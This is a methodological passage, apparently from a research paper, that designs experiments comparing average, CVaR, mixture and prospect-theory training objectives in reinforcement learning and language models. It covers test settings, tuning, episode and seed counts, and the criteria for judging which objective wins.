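| Lower tail only | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Upper tail only | 0.44% | 7.0% |
| Polynomial | 0.44% | 2.7% |
| Value function, reference point 0 | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Value function, reference point 10 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Polynomial and value function, reference point 0 | 0.57% | 1.4% |
| Polynomial and value function, reference point 10 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

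The polynomial and its lower-tail match switch at the same chance of a rare loss, but at very different chances of a rare gain. No two objectives in the table share both switching points.

The test needs deterministic policies, because these figures assume that the agent must commit to one option. If it could randomise, an agent with polynomial weighting would take the gamble on 200 in about three quarters of episodes once the chance of winning reached 0.36%. It would also keep taking the other gamble occasionally until the chance of −20 reached 6.25%, where the average-maximising agent stops too.

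### Settings in which the objectives disagree

Five settings cover the main disputes, and each has a prediction that researchers can write down before training.

In an experiment with real gains, the agent chooses between a certain 10 and a gamble that gives 200 with a 0.7% chance and 8 otherwise. A reliable check confirms every 200. Only the polynomial scores the gamble higher than the certain 10. The gamble averages 9.3, so a user with one attempt does slightly worse on average than with the certain 10, but a user who keeps the best of eight attempts gets 18.5 on average.

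*False gains.* The recorded rewards are the same, but each 200 is a scoring error for an outcome worth −50, so the gamble's true average is 7.6. Raising the chance of the error to 2% would also make the average and the mixture wrongly favor the gamble, but not CVaR.

A classifier is trained on easy questions, but a random 5% of the training labels are wrong. The quantity to predict is the probability the classifier should give to the right answer.

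*Heavy-tailed losses.* A gamble pays 12, minus a loss that occurs in 1% of episodes. The loss is at least 50 and follows a power law with a tail index of 1.5, so it averages 150 when it occurs. The alternative is again a guaranteed 10.

One experiment shifts the population towards a rare group. The first model has a loss of 1 on everybody. The second has a loss of 0.8 on the majority and 3.5 on a minority that makes up 5% of the training data but half of the people the model later serves. After the shift, the second model's average loss is 2.15, while the first model's is still 1.

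| Setting | Average | CVaR, α = 0.10 | Mixture | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gains | certain 10 | certain 10 | certain 10 | gamble |
| False gains | certain 10 | certain 10 | certain 10 | gamble |
| Wrong labels | 95% | 50% | 90% | 89% |
| Heavy-tailed losses | gamble | certain 10 | certain 10 | certain 10 |
| Shift towards a rare group | uneven model | even model | even model | even model |

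The first two settings distinguish the polynomial from the mixture, wrong labels distinguish CVaR from both, and the last two settings distinguish the average from all the others. An experiment with only a rare group or only heavy losses could show that some risk aversion helps, but not whether a mixture or prospect weighting is better. The lower-tail weighting should lead to the same choices as the mixture in all five settings.

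The predictions for heavy-tailed losses hold only with enough data. These losses all fall in the worst tenth, so an error of 1 point in the sample's average loss becomes an error of 10 points in CVaR, but only about 2.0 in the mixture and 2.4 in the polynomial. Results from CVaR training should therefore vary most from run to run, and researchers should record that spread as a separate result.

### Giving every objective a fair chance

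All the agents should start from the same network and use the same optimiser. Lepel and Barakat's policy gradient makes this possible because changing the objective changes only the score that multiplies each episode's update. Their theorem requires a smooth weighting function. CVaR's weighting function has a corner at α, but the formula still gives the standard CVaR gradient when rewards are continuous.

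Each objective also needs the same tuning budget. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running such experiments, recommends two stages. Researchers first try a set of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), widening the range if the best value lies at its edge. They then run the chosen settings again for the comparison. In this experiment, they should tune each agent on its own objective. They should fix α, a and b in advance, because changing those changes the objective.

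Time limits on episodes matter more for tail measures than for averages. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Short limits cut off the worst results, so the algorithm looked better on average and much less variable. A CVaR estimate made under a short limit could therefore mostly reflect the limit rather than the algorithm.

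The objectives also use different amounts of the data in a batch. For weights that average 1, a standard measure of how many equally weighted examples would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\int_0^1 w'(u)^2\,du}$$

A batch of 100 is worth 100 examples under the average, 90 under the mixture, 72 under the polynomial and 10 under CVaR at α = 0.10. Equalising these numbers at 100 would take batches of about 111 for the mixture, 139 for the polynomial and 1,000 for CVaR. Researchers should run the comparison both ways. Equal batches show which objective makes better use of limited experience, and equal effective samples show which gives the better policy when noise is less of an obstacle. (In reinforcement learning the size of the reward affects gradient noise too, so it is worth measuring that noise directly.)

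Another control tests Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues' explanation that pessimism helps by keeping behaviour varied. An agent could be trained to maximise average return plus a bonus for varied behaviour, with the bonus tuned so that its behaviour is as varied as the risk-averse agent's. Its performance would show how much of any improvement comes from exploration alone.

Researchers should first score every agent on every training objective. Each agent should score best on its own objective, or tie within the margin of error. If an average-trained agent has a better CVaR than the CVaR-trained agent, the CVaR training has failed, as may have happened in several of the studies in the previous section. Researchers should then fix the training, for instance with return capping, or report the results as a comparison of algorithms rather than objectives. Checking each method on a two-option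 problem with a known answer, like the switching test, would catch a mistaken gradient or a reversed weighting curve before the large training runs begin.

### How many test episodes?

Tail measures need more test episodes than averages because most episodes say little about the tail. Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation*, give the variance of a CVaR estimate from a large sample of $n$ losses as

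$$\frac{1}{n\,\alpha^2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[(L-\mathrm{VaR})_+\big]$$

*Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves a limit result with the same variance term. For losses with a standard normal distribution, let $z$ be the VaR and $\varphi$ the height of the bell curve at $z$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L-z)_+\big]=\varphi-\alpha z,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(L-z)_+^2\big]=\alpha(1+z^2)-z\varphi$$

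At α = 0.05, $z$ is 1.645 and $\varphi$ is 0.103, so the two expressions are 0.0209 and 0.0156. The variance of the excess is $0.0156-0.0209^2=0.0152$, and dividing by $0.05^2$ gives 6.1. The figure for the average is 1, so estimating CVaR takes about six times as many episodes to reach the same standard error. At α = 0.01 the factor is 21.

The table applies these factors to a test of two policies whose rewards have a standard deviation of 10. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point at the 5% significance level. The last column gives the factor for exponentially distributed losses, which have a longer tail and for which the formula simplifies to $2/\alpha-1$.

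| Measure | Factor, normal losses | Episodes per policy, normal losses | Factor, exponential losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1,570 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 2.0 | 3,200 | 7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 3.7 | 5,800 | 19 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 6.1 | 9,500 | 39 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 21 | 33,000 | 199 |

The difference between two policies may be larger in the tail, which makes it easier to detect. Suppose two policies have the same average reward, but one has a standard deviation of 9 and the other 10. The first policy's CVaR at α = 0.05 is then 2.1 points better, and about 2,000 episodes per policy are enough to detect that.

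Measuring the matched pair on its own objectives takes far fewer episodes. With normally distributed outcomes, estimating the mixture's value takes only 3% more episodes than estimating the average, and estimating the polynomial's value takes 12% more.

All these figures rely on a normal approximation, which fails when the variance is infinite, as it is for the power-law losses above. For losses with known limits, a bound proved by Brown in 2007 avoids the assumption. In the form that *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) gives, the chance that a sample understates the true CVaR by more than

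$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}$$

is at most δ, where $a$ and $b$ are here the smallest and largest possible losses. Ensuring that the understatement is no more than a tenth of the range, with 95% confidence at α = 0.05, takes about 41,000 episodes. The bound covers the least favourable distributions, so most experiments would need far fewer.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. Deo and Murthy's method stretches ordinary random inputs towards the extremes and reweights the results. It treats the loss as a black box but requires the probability distribution of the inputs. It therefore suits a simulator that draws traffic or weather from a known distribution, but not prompts from real users, whose distribution is unknown.

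### How many training runs?

Extra test episodes make the measurement of one trained policy more precise, but they don't show what another training run would produce. Suppose the true CVaR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each run gets 1,000 test episodes whose rewards have a standard deviation of 10. At α = 0.05 the measurement error is about 0.8 points, so the measured values have a standard deviation of 2.15 points. Using 10,000 test episodes per run would reduce that only to 2.02. Detecting a 2-point difference between two objectives would take 18 runs of each with 1,000 episodes per run, or 16 with 10,000.

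Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show in *How Many Random Seeds?* that results from a few runs can be misleading. They used the same algorithm to train two agents on a simulated running task, five times each, and found a significant difference between them, with a p-value of 0.031.

To choose the number of runs, they recommend a pilot study with at least 20 runs, because small pilots tend to underestimate the variation. In one of their examples, this leads a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are necessary. They also recommend doing more runs than the formula gives, using Welch's t-test (which allows the two groups to have different variances), and setting a stricter significance level when there are several comparisons. With five planned comparisons, the stricter level raises the 18 runs above to 27.

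Occasional failed runs are a separate problem. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, did very badly on a simple navigation task. An experiment with ten runs has a 60% chance of including no such failure. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately. Patterson and colleagues suggest reporting tolerance intervals, which estimate a range containing, say, 90% of all runs. Unlike a confidence interval for the average, a tolerance interval doesn't shrink towards zero width as runs are added, because the runs themselves differ.

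In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues note that 3 to 10 runs are common because more would often take too much compute, but that stable medians on a 26-game Atari benchmark would need 50 to 100. They recommend combining runs from many tasks, reporting intervals from a stratified bootstrap (which resamples the runs within each task), and using the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores). Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 samples. Experimenters can follow both recommendations by using the bootstrap only when there are many tasks.

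The interquartile mean is a poor choice here because it removes the failures that a risk-averse method is supposed to prevent. Patterson and colleagues criticize its use on a single task for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profiles suit this experiment better because they plot the share of runs that score above each level, so bad runs stay visible.

Researchers should also report CVaR in two ways. The first is to calculate it within each run and average over runs, which is what the objective targets. The second is to calculate it over the pooled test episodes from all runs, which matters to someone who will train once and deploy the result. If one run in 20 fails completely, the pooled worst 5% consists of that run's episodes, while the within-run average changes much less.

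### A version for language models

In a language-model experiment, the tail should be the worst responses to each prompt, in both training and testing. Every version would start from the same model, sample the same number of responses per prompt and train on the same proxy reward.

Existing methods cover parts of prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues' KTO leaves out probability weighting. *Humanline* (2025) restores it and argues that training outputs should come from the distribution people perceive, which has an inverse-S shape. In its example, people treat a 20% chance of $100 as 30% and a 60% chance of $50 as 50%. But KTO learns from labelled responses with its own loss, so testing it against CVaR would again change several things at once. A cleaner test would apply prospect theory's value function and probability weights to the rewards of sampled responses, and use the same policy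 gradient for every objective.

The drift penalty should be averaged outside the risk measure so that it can't push harmless responses into the tail. Since extra drift can raise rewards, researchers should also adjust the penalty so that the models drift equally far, and repeat the comparison at several amounts of drift.

An independent evaluator should then score 64 responses to each test prompt. It should have a different base model and different training data from the proxy, and it should not be used for tuning. Researchers would sort the scores for each prompt, then average the lowest scores across all prompts, then the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. The resulting quantile curve shows the whole trade-off instead of one tail fraction chosen afterwards.

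A second curve would plot the evaluator's average score for the same responses, ranked by proxy reward. If the curve turns down at the top, the highest proxy scores include errors, and extra weight on the upper tail should make the downturn worse. If the curve keeps rising, the proxy's best responses are probably good, and extra weight on the upper tail might help.

The evaluator may share some of the proxy's mistakes, so people should rate samples too, without knowing which objective produced them. For each prompt, they could rate the four lowest-scoring responses, the four highest and four chosen at random from the 56 in between. Each randomly chosen response would count 14 times in the estimates. Using 300 prompts would give 1,200 random ratings per model. If none of those responses were harmful, the harmful share of the middle group would probably be below about 0.25%.

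Experimenters should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole training runs first and then prompts, because responses from one trained model aren't independent evidence about a training objective, however many there are.

### Which results would favour which objective?

Before training, researchers need to set the smallest difference that matters, such as a fifth of the standard deviation of the reward, and decide how much average performance they will give up to improve CVaR by one point. They can then claim that two objectives perform equally well only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within plus or minus the smallest difference that matters. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small study can easily miss a real one.

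The results would favor **prospect weighting** if the polynomial beat its lower-tail match on real gains, measured by what the user receives. Upper-tail weight alone should also beat the average there. If the intended use could produce false gains, the polynomial must also avoid a material loss when gains are false. If the complete theory beat CVaR but the polynomial only tied with its lower-tail match, the extra weight on good outcomes would not explain the improvement. The factorial results would then show whether it came from the value function, the reference point or the milder weight on bad outcomes.

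**CVaR** would be the better choice if it produced a better tail on the independent score than any mixture, without worsening the average unacceptably. The 11.2% mixture is too mild to test this by itself, so researchers should also train mixtures with CVaR shares of, say, 50% and 90%. CVaR's advantage should also hold at the level of label errors expected in practice.

A mixture would be the best choice if it achieved most of CVaR's improvement in the tail with a much smaller drop in average performance, and if adding upper-tail weight brought no further benefit. A reasonable standard would be four fifths of the improvement with less than half the drop.

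**The plain average** would be the better choice if no other objective meaningfully improved the independent tail score, if the improvements required giving up more than the agreed amount, or if average training with matched exploration did equally well. If a risk-averse objective raised the average score without improving the tail, that would be a reason to use it as a training aid early on and then switch to the average.
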